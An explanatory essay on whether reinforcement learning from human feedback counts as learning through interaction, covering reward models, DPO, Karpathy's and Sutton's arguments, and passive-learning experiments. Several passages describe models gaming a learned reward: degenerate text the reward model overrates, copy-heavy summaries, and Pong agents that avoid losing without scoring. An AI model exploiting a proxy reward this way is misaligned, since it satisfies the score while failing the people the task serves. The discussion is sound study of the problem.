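# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as learning through interaction with the world

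## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare several of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will pick. Further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI first applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

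RLHF raises two questions. The first is whether it counts as learning through interaction. Reinforcement learning usually involves agents that act, see what happens and adapt, such as a program playing a video game or a robot learning to walk. In RLHF, a language model writes text and gets a score, which may or may not be the same thing. The second question is about grounding, which is whatever connects words or internal states to the things in the world they are about. Animals and robots get some of that connection by physically moving among those things, but it is not obvious that a language model gets any of it from human feedback. Both answers depend on the details of the procedure, especially where the reward comes from.

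*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives two replies an assistant might make when somebody asks how to sleep better. The short one, typical of early language models, recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one uses headings and lists, and recommends the same wake time even at weekends, five to ten minutes of morning light, no caffeine after lunch, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Most people who read both would probably pick the long one. Their choice would not show whether its advice helps anybody sleep, which could be learned only from the nights that followed.

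### From predicting text to choosing actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step produces a completion. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model on web pages, books and code, adjusting its parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions would continue that way.

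In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) describe the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

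Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many trials its policy shifts towards heating a cold room and keeping the heater off in a warm one. How fast the room warms up depends on physics, which the thermostat does not control. The environment is whatever receives the learner's actions and returns observations and rewards by a process the learner does not control.

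In RLHF, the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole completion, and the reward is a single number for that completion. There is no transition rule, because developers draw the prompts from a dataset and the model's completion doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit. Multi-turn versions exist, but they are not the standard setup. In the lecture, Lambert labels the arrangement "No environment". Whether that label is accurate depends on what counts as an environment, since something does receive the completion and return a score.

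### The comparisons and the reward model

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow a question-and-answer format. Developers produce this model by supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on example requests paired with good replies. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples, then 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

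The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each prompt, and a rater, a person who compares or scores outputs for training, picks the best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the OpenAI work that brought the method to pretrained language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed raters four answers at a time. They asked for choices because people had trouble scoring answers consistently on an absolute scale. The choices were still noisy. When the researchers judged summaries and the sentiment of short texts, two of them picked the same answer out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired raters 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on sentiment.

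Human choices are also scarce. In the same experiments the policy went through two million practice answers, while the raters supplied between 5,000 and 60,000 comparisons. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for prompt x and answer y. To turn such numbers into predictions about raters, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

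P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives a score of 1 to the long answer about sleep and 0 to the short one, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the long answer is σ(1), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the reward model uses the same formula in reverse. Training adjusts the parameters to make the raters' recorded choices probable, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded pairs. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, a well-fitted model scores A about 1 point higher than B. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 11 and 10 predict the same choices as 1 and 0. The reward therefore has no natural zero, and its unit is the raters' tendency to choose one text over another. The formula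 also treats disagreement as noise around a single score per answer. The 27 raters who chose B may have wanted a short reply, and a single score cannot record that.

### Optimising the policy

With the reward model in place, the reinforcement learning can begin:

1. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. An algorithm, in the classic recipe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the others less so.
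4. The cycle starts again with the slightly changed model.

In the simplest version no rater takes part in this loop.

Left to itself, the loop would drive the model towards whatever text happens to get the highest score, including text that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

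Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained on answers like the starting model's, so its scores become unreliable for very different answers. The penalty also preserves variety in the policy's answers. In their experiments on style, where raters judged only the style, it kept the text coherent and on topic.

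This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out on the basis of earlier work:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, we divide the objective by −β and add and subtract log Z(x). This gives the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. The policy that maximizes the original objective minimizes this expression. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the right-hand side of the formula. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

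Suppose the sleep assistant has only two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. Each starts with a probability of 50%, and β is 0.5. A's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.39, and B's by e⁰, which is 1. After rescaling, A's probability is 7.39/8.39, or 88%. The penalty keeps the optimum below 100%. Always answering A would give a reward of 1 minus a penalty of about 0.35, or 0.65, whereas the 88% mixture gives 0.88 minus 0.16, or 0.72.

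The assistant's output depends heavily on β. At β = 1 it would give answer A 73% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. At β = 0.1 it would give A more than 99.9% of the time, so it would almost always give the answer that only a moderate majority of raters prefer. The output also depends on A's starting probability. If A had started at 1%, the same reward and β = 0.5 would raise it only to about 7%, and an answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero.

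The formula depends only on the starting model and the learned reward. If a person follows answer A and sleeps well, no term in the formula changes. Facts about sleep can affect the result only through the starting model, if the pretraining text described what helps, or through the reward, if the raters knew it when they chose. But the formula describes an ideal end point. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Actual training approaches the optimum by sampling, so its results depend partly on which answers come up.

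Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models show how closely the outcome can follow the raters' preferences. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries. The researchers suspected that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since copying is an easy way to be accurate. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying.

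### Training without a reward model, and without human raters

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x,y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so the term that nobody can compute cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

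−log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)] )

for each recorded pair in which a rater chose A over B. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, just a fixed file of comparisons. In the sleep example, with 73 of 100 raters choosing A and β = 0.5, the average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1, and that happens when the policy gives A a probability of 88%. DPO and the longer procedure aim at the same point, though in practice they can land in different places. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, which explains its popularity. Preference training is a convenient name for both methods, and for any other fine-tuning on human comparisons.

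The rater can also be a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on these choices in the usual way. (In a separate stage, the model being trained criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions.) Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. For instance, AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. AI judges also lack the first-hand experience that human raters can draw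 on, which matters for grounding, because they have only what people have written about such experience.

### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is now one stage among several, and some developers leave it out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the stage meant to make models helpful, harmless and honest. The dominant approach for reasoning models and agents is training on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a test suite or a known answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, reports that developers using this approach often skip preference training entirely because it shapes "taste well and correctness poorly".

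Other recipes keep both. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, puts reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding first and RLHF last. Its RLHF stage uses 75,815 prompts from an older public dataset and a ready-made open reward model, with no new human labels, so the human judgement in it is second-hand. Many tasks also have no reliable automatic check, such as a test suite for code, and Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see a growing reliance on RLHF for these tasks. Sleep advice is one example, because no program can read a paragraph about wake times and caffeine and determine whether the person who asked will sleep.

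## What counts as interacting with an environment

To judge Lambert's label for RLHF, "No environment", it helps to start from a definition of interaction that has nothing to do with language models. Three conditions cover most of what people mean when they say that an animal or a robot learns by interacting with its surroundings:

1. The learner acts itself.
2. What it observes next depends on its action.
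3. The signal that changes it comes from the action's effects.

Each condition excludes some cases. Someone who learns about cooking only by watching videos does not act. A football fan who shouts at the television does act, but the shouting does not affect the match. An apprentice baker who is marked only on following the recipe acts and sees the resulting loaf, but the marks do not depend on how the loaf turns out.

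### Five test cases

A dog that learns to sit for biscuits meets all three conditions. It sits, the trainer gives it a biscuit, and the biscuit makes it more likely to sit next time. The reward depends on the trainer's judgement of whether the sit was good enough, so having a human judge does not rule out interaction.

Postal chess also counts as interacting with an environment, though it requires almost no physical activity. Two players exchange moves on postcards, and each may wait a week for a single line of notation. But each reply depends on the player's previous move and on an opponent the player does not control, and the moves determine the result of the game. Pretraining resembles studying a book of old games by covering the page and guessing each move. The reader sees the same notation as a postal player, but the guesses do not change the printed moves.

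AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, is a harder case because its opponent is a copy of the learner. But the program cannot change which moves are legal or what counts as checkmate, and a losing move still loses even if the network rated it highly. All three conditions hold, even though the world consists only of a board and a few rules.

A system that chooses advertisements is less clear-cut. It picks an advertisement for each visitor to a website, records whether the visitor clicks, and shifts towards advertisements that get clicks. Its choice affects whether that visitor clicks but not who arrives next, whereas a chess move affects the rest of the game. The system counts as interacting with an environment if a learner only has to observe some result of its action, but not if the action has to change the situation that the learner faces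 next.

RLHF is most like a student learning from a teacher's marks on essays. The student writes an essay, the teacher marks it, and the next question comes from the syllabus regardless of the essay or its mark. Whether the mark comes from the essay's effects depends on which effects count. The mark reflects the essay's effect on the teacher. But if the essay proposes a way to drain a marsh, the teacher marks the proposal without testing it, whereas a dog's trainer sees the dog sit.

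### Two ways to write RLHF down

The one-step form of RLHF is a contextual bandit, where the context is what the learner sees before it acts, in this case the prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call preference-based training a "degenerate" decision process because the episode ends after a single response. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states more generally that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit when actions have no effect on the next state. The advertising system is a bandit for the same reason.

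The one-step formulation is older than large language models. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All*, machine translation researchers applied it to improve their systems during use, with users' noisy and sparse feedback as the reward. The formulation does not specify whether a live person or a trained network supplies the reward.

In the bandit formulation of *REBEL* (2024), each whole answer is a single "arm", or possible action, so there are as many arms as possible answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary of the LLaMA models as 32,000 tokens, which allows about a billion answers of two tokens and more than 10^450 answers of a hundred.

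Chaudhari and colleagues prefer to describe the same training one token at a time. The state is then the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule is

next state = [current state, chosen token]

where the brackets mean that the token goes on the end of the text. If the text so far is "Go to bed at the same" and the model picks "time", the next state is "Go to bed at the same time", with probability 1. The table sets both descriptions beside the one that Zhang and colleagues give for a model that works as an agent, for example by searching the web.

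| | Whole answer (bandit) | Token by token | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the text so far | A wider situation, which the model sees only in part |
| Action | A complete answer | One token | Text or a tool call |
| What follows | The episode ends | The same text plus the token | Search results, user messages or other outside responses |
| Reward | One score | Usually one score, at the end | Scores for progress and for the finished task |

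Formally, the token-by-token description has a series of states that each depend on the last action, which the bandit description lacks, but these states depend on nothing else. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, point out that the language model is its own simulator because it can produce a complete episode for any prompt without outside help. Similarly, when a person writes in a notebook, each word changes what is on the page, but the page adds nothing.

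A process can involve interaction even when the result of each action is certain. In chess, the rules determine the position after each move, but the player then has to deal with a reply, and in self-play the program has to play on to discover whether a promising move loses. Nothing comparable happens between two tokens of an answer. Treating each token as a separate action also makes no difference to the training problem. *REBEL* notes that a method for the bandit version, in which the whole answer is one action, carries over to any process with certain transitions. If RLHF is interaction, the reason must be something other than the choice to treat tokens as separate actions.

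### Where the environment begins, and where the people are

The line between a learner and its environment is partly a matter of choice. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) observes that researchers can often put the same pre-processing step on either side of the line, and that this choice affects even basic quantities such as the value of a state. The usual rule is that anything the learner cannot change at will belongs to the environment. Under that rule, a robot's motors are part of its environment, and so is the reward model in RLHF, because training the policy does not change the reward model. RLHF therefore has an environment, though it only supplies prompts and scores.

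Xu and colleagues move the boundary between learner and environment the other way. They use the language model's own log probabilities as the reward, R(s,a) = log π(a|s), and raters' choices correct those probabilities directly. The policy, the growing text and the reward are all inside one network, and only the raters are outside it. The formal boundary can therefore go almost anywhere, and its position does not determine how much the learner finds out from the environment.

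In the standard recipe no person is on the other side during optimisation, only a fixed reward model. Suppose that every rater went off long answers on the evening before optimisation began. Each update to the language model would be exactly the same. (Developers can collect fresh comparisons between rounds and refit the reward model, which brings people back in at intervals.)

The advertising system has the same one-step form as RLHF but differs on this point. When visitors tire of an advertisement, they stop clicking, and the system's choices shift. To make it match RLHF, its owners would have to fit a click predictor to last year's records, disconnect the website and train the system on the predictions. The system would still act and get rewards, but no visitor would see the advertisements it chose, and changes in visitors' tastes would not affect it.

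### Human feedback with a real environment

In the work that popularised the method, the learner had an environment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. At each step the agent received an observation and sent back an action, and the simulator computed what happened next. A simulator normally also supplies a reward, such as the game score, but the researchers withheld it. Instead, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair.

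Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted in the simulator and learned from predicted rewards. The system sent pairs of clips to a person, choosing the pairs on which several copies of the reward predictor disagreed most. And the predictors trained on all the comparisons collected so far. They gave a reward r(o,a) to each observation o and action a, and the sum over a clip determined how likely a person was to prefer it:

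P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(sum of r(o,a) over clip 1 − sum of r(o,a) over clip 2)

This applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to stretches of behaviour instead of texts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the sum lets the predictor spread credit over the steps that preferred clips tend to contain, whereas the bandit version attaches a single reward to an entire answer.

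People took three to five seconds to answer a typical query, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. With 700 comparisons, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents had mixed results with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the real score with the same algorithm, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from one training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

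The backflip experiment is more convincing because no reward function for a backflip existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves made in less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, while the simulator responded to all of it.

Christiano and colleagues also removed a less obvious source of guidance, the rule in many simulators that ends an episode when the robot falls over. An agent can learn from that rule alone that falling is bad. Without it, the simulator still determined the results of the agent's actions, but the agent could learn which results were good only from human comparisons.

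Human feedback and an environment are therefore separate features, and training can have either without the other. The backflipping robot had both. AlphaZero had an environment but no human feedback. RLHF for language models kept the human comparisons but dropped the simulator. This also changed what raters were judging, because they could see whether the robot landed or fell, but they can't see whether a language model's advice about sleep works when someone follows it.

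### Karpathy's Go player

The best-known argument that RLHF hardly deserves its name comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, imagines training AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players, in the way that developers train chatbots. The argument has five steps:

1. AlphaGo learned from the reward that mattered, which was winning the game.
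2. An RLHF version would learn from impressions. People would look at two board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate their taste, and the program would learn to play moves that led to high-scoring positions.
3. The result would be a poor player. Impressions can be misleading about who is going to win. Worse, in Karpathy's view, optimisation would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the reward model happened to score very highly.
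4. A language model's reward model has both faults. It predicts what raters like and does not check whether an answer solves the problem. If training goes on too long, the model may respond to many prompts with something like "The the the the", because the reward model happens to score it highly. Developers have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.
5. RLHF is therefore barely reinforcement learning, and it lacks the power of the training that produced AlphaGo.

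Karpathy grants that RLHF is useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, so comparing answers uses a skill that writing demonstrations doesn't.

The claim about power may well be right, but it does not follow that the method isn't reinforcement learning. A bandit problem is still a reinforcement learning problem, and textbooks commonly start with it. Nobody tells the learner the correct action, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring reward, and it learns nothing about those it never tries. Xu and colleagues make this point about language models, which can use human feedback only on responses they generate and so have to explore like any other reinforcement learner. A misleading reward makes the results worse, but the procedure is still reinforcement learning.

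Unlike a language model in RLHF, the Go program in Karpathy's analogy would still change the board with its moves and face an opponent's replies. Karpathy replaced only the source of the reward. Christiano and colleagues did the same with robots and video games, often with good results. The method probably worked better there than it would in Go because raters could judge what they saw more easily. Anybody can tell within two seconds that a robot has fallen over, but very few people can compare two Go positions and tell which one wins, and then only roughly.

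The worry about strange high-scoring outputs is stronger, and the same experiments support it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up long, repetitive volleys. The early clips covered only part of what the agents later did, so the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during training. The standard language-model recipe keeps the reward model fixed throughout optimisation, so it runs the same risk, although the KL penalty reduces it.

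Karpathy's post, from August 2024, makes a claim that is now out of date, that nobody had convincingly shown "production-grade *actual* RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. By December 2025 he was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review of the year that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the approach famous, at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. He reports that the share has been growing at the leading developers. A test suite can now score the Java rewrite, but scoring a joke still depends on someone judging whether it is funny.

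### How much to require

On the most permissive view, any trial and error driven by a reward is learning through interaction. The learner must act and receive a reward that depends on its action, but the reward can come from any source and the learner need not observe anything else. RLHF easily qualifies, but so does a program that guesses numbers to find the highest value of a formula, so the view fails to distinguish interacting with something from optimising it.

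The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in *Richard Sutton* (2025), his interview with Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. Patel suggested that even next-token prediction is "very short-horizon RL", since the model guesses a token and is then shown the actual one. But pretraining fails even the permissive test, because the token in the training text does not depend on the guess, any more than the printed move in the chess book does. Pretraining also supplies the correct answer, whereas a reward would only score the answer the model tried.

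Sutton's own view is much stricter. He said of learning from experience, "You do things, you see what happens, and that's what you learn from." This covers all three conditions, and Sutton added others. The learner needs a goal that concerns the world outside it, and predicting tokens does not qualify because the prediction does not influence the tokens. The learner must also predict what will follow from its actions and change when something else happens. Finally, it must learn from what its normal life supplies, which does not include examples of the right action. When Patel offered school as a counterexample, Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception and that nobody should base a theory on it. He would therefore set aside the student with the marked essays, the case most like RLHF.

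RLHF does not come up by name in that interview, and some of the criticism fits pretraining better. Sutton objected that a language model has no right thing to say, because the right thing is whatever brings reward, but RLHF does supply a reward. He also accepted that a model training on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, though he compared this to planning and distinguished it from learning how the physical world behaves. RLHF still falls short of his standard because the model does not see what happens after it answers. During optimisation, nobody reads the answer, acts on it or asks a follow-up question. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton described post-training as people making sure that the model's knowledge is correct and then freezing it.

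Sutton's objection to freezing a model after training is about when learning stops, not whether the model learned through interaction. A dog that learned nothing new after the age of five would still have learned to sit by interacting with its trainer. Sutton praises AlphaZero for learning from experience without human knowledge, even though its network had finished training before it played its matches against other programs. His view also doesn't require the learner to have a body. He told Sequoia Capital that a machine that learns from experience could operate entirely on the internet, routing data or working as an assistant that gradually learns what its user wants.

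On their own, the three conditions put RLHF between these views. The language model acts, because it writes the answers that get scored. Each answer affects the score the model receives, which is a single number, but not the next prompt. The score is a prediction of how a person would judge the answer, so it comes from the answer's effects only if a predicted judgement counts as one of them.

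## Learning from one's own outputs and learning from recorded ones

RLHF meets the first condition of interaction, that the learner itself acts, but DPO in its usual form does not, because it trains a model on recorded answers that other models may have written. To find out how much this matters, researchers have compared learners that act with learners that only receive the results of another's actions, most famously in an experiment with kittens.

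### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they put pairs of kittens on a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other one along, so both saw much the same scenes. After eight weeks Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of being able to. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to develop this kind of vision.

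In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had simply made the passive kittens unresponsive. A kitten walked while seeing with one eye and, at other times, rode passively while seeing with the other. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other, whereas general unresponsiveness would have affected its performance with both eyes.

Other laboratories had trouble replicating the carousel result, however. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that passive kittens just pay less attention to their surroundings. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Kittens that paid more attention learned to judge depth without walking. Held had also found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted when they walked but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other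 researchers, however, found adaptation after passive movement, or after none at all. By the late 1970s the usual view was that moving oneself helps but is not essential.

The carousel also prevented the passive kitten from both choosing where to go and accessing the other kitten's muscle commands. Without those commands, the passive kitten could not connect a particular movement with the change in the scene that followed.

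### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the carousel for Atari games. Two networks with the same architecture trained on the same data in the same order, but only the active one chose the moves. The passive network received a full record of each move, the screens before and after it, and the points it earned, so it had more information than the passive kitten. Across 57 games, it still generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active network.

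This happens because each network estimates how many points every available move will eventually bring, and then usually makes the move with the highest estimate. The active network rarely makes moves that it rates poorly, so the data contain few examples of them. The passive network has to extrapolate, and some of its estimates are too high. When the active network overrates a move, it makes the move, earns fewer points than it predicted and lowers the estimate. The passive network can't correct its estimates this way because it never tries the moves that it overrates. Halfway through training, the two networks rated different moves highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

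In a harsher version, the passive network began as an exact copy of an already trained one. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. In all but the easiest games the copy's play soon collapsed, even though it had started out playing well and the network generating its data was initially identical to it. Extra training on the same data did not help, and in the basic set-up it made the passive network worse. But when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, the gap between the two networks shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

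Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that a learner usually has to generate at least some of its own experience to learn stably, because otherwise it exploits gaps in the data. The evidence is strong for networks that learn to estimate the value of moves, since their errors lead them towards the moves that the data cover least. It is weaker for imitation, because when the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates directly, most of the difference in performance between them disappeared, and in some games all of it did.

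During practice in this experiment, the passive network also received points from a real game. If it overrated a move and tried it, the resulting points showed that the move was bad. In RLHF, when a fixed reward model overrates an answer, its score does not correct the error.

### When a model's own choices look like evidence

Imitation has a different weakness, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices predicts the expert's games very well, because the prize is always in the box the expert opens.

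Now the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random. But in all its data the opened box contained the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box that the model opens, the mistaken and the correct inference are:

mistaken: P(θ = a | a) = 1

correct: P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an intervention, which here means a choice the model made without the information the expert had. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice is not evidence about where the prize is.

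The error can survive contact with real results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose that a model imitating this expert starts with a probability of 1/5 for each machine being the best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes:

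own choice counted as evidence: (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

own choice treated as an intervention: 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13

In the first calculation, losing on machine 3 makes the model more confident in machine 3, because an expert would probably have had a good reason to play it. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it counted its choices as evidence, but ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions.

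In a conversation, a language model's own words are its actions and the user's words are its observations. Pretraining does not distinguish the two, so a model that has written something false may continue as if a well-informed author had written it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that keeps going back to cheeseburgers after the customer explains that the menu is tacos. They expect this problem to be negligible when the conversation contains enough information about the facts, and serious when the conversation is ambiguous. They think retraining a model on large amounts of its own text would only confirm its biases.

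Their remedy requires the model to make its own choices, after which the expert shows what the right choices would have been. Recorded demonstrations cannot provide these corrections, because the expert who made them never faced the situations that the model's choices lead to.

On-policy RLHF avoids the crudest form of the error, in which a model simply copies its own answers, because the model learns from the scores those answers receive. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". In RLHF, the score is the only effect that reaches the model, so the model can learn from its answers only what the score conveys.

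### What passive training can teach

A learner that never acts during training can still learn how to act later. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment from records of others' experiments. In the simplest task, five variables influence one another in a pattern that changes every episode. The agent can first set each variable in turn and observe the effect on the others, and then it has to make one particular variable as large as possible. During training, however, the agent only learned to imitate an expert's recorded actions.

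The researchers excluded from the training data any case in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly. In the tests, D was a main influence on E, and the agent had to discover this by experiment and use it. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen.

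Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object brought a reward. With four worked examples in its prompt, it could solve cases where the correct feature had never been correct in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

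These results are compatible with the two-box example. The prize-or-frog expert had private knowledge, so the model could copy the choice but not the reason for it. In the task with five variables, the expert worked everything out from experiments whose results were also in the data. The learner could therefore pick up the whole method from passive training, but it still had to interact with the system at test time, by running experiments itself, to get the missing facts. Lampinen and colleagues add that their tasks were small and that they expect active training to produce more robust strategies. They suggest that one benefit of RLHF may be that it trains a model on its own outputs.

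### Comparing offline and on-policy preference training

On-policy training uses outputs that the current model has just produced, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of recorded ones. By 2024 several groups had found that this difference mattered, which had not been obvious because DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples help. In one artificial task, the best answer was the shortest, which the starting model rarely produced, and training on fresher samples worked better and faster. In another, the best answer had the average length of answers in the dataset, about 203, which the starting model already produced often, and freshness made little difference. If the best answers are rare at first, the model has to shift towards them gradually,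 and new samples show how far it has shifted. The pattern held for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on more realistic preference data. Tajwar and colleagues nevertheless classify on-policy RLHF as "offline model-based RL", because a model of the raters, fitted to old data, scores every new answer.

A more formal account came from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*. It concerns coverage, which is how well the recorded answers represent those that a trained model might give. In their analysis the recorded answers come from the starting model π_ref. Global coverage means that for some fixed number K,

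π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ K

for every prompt x, every answer y and every possible policy π. In effect, the starting model has to give each possible answer a probability of at least 1/K. The possible answers are so numerous that K would have to be astronomically large. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF.

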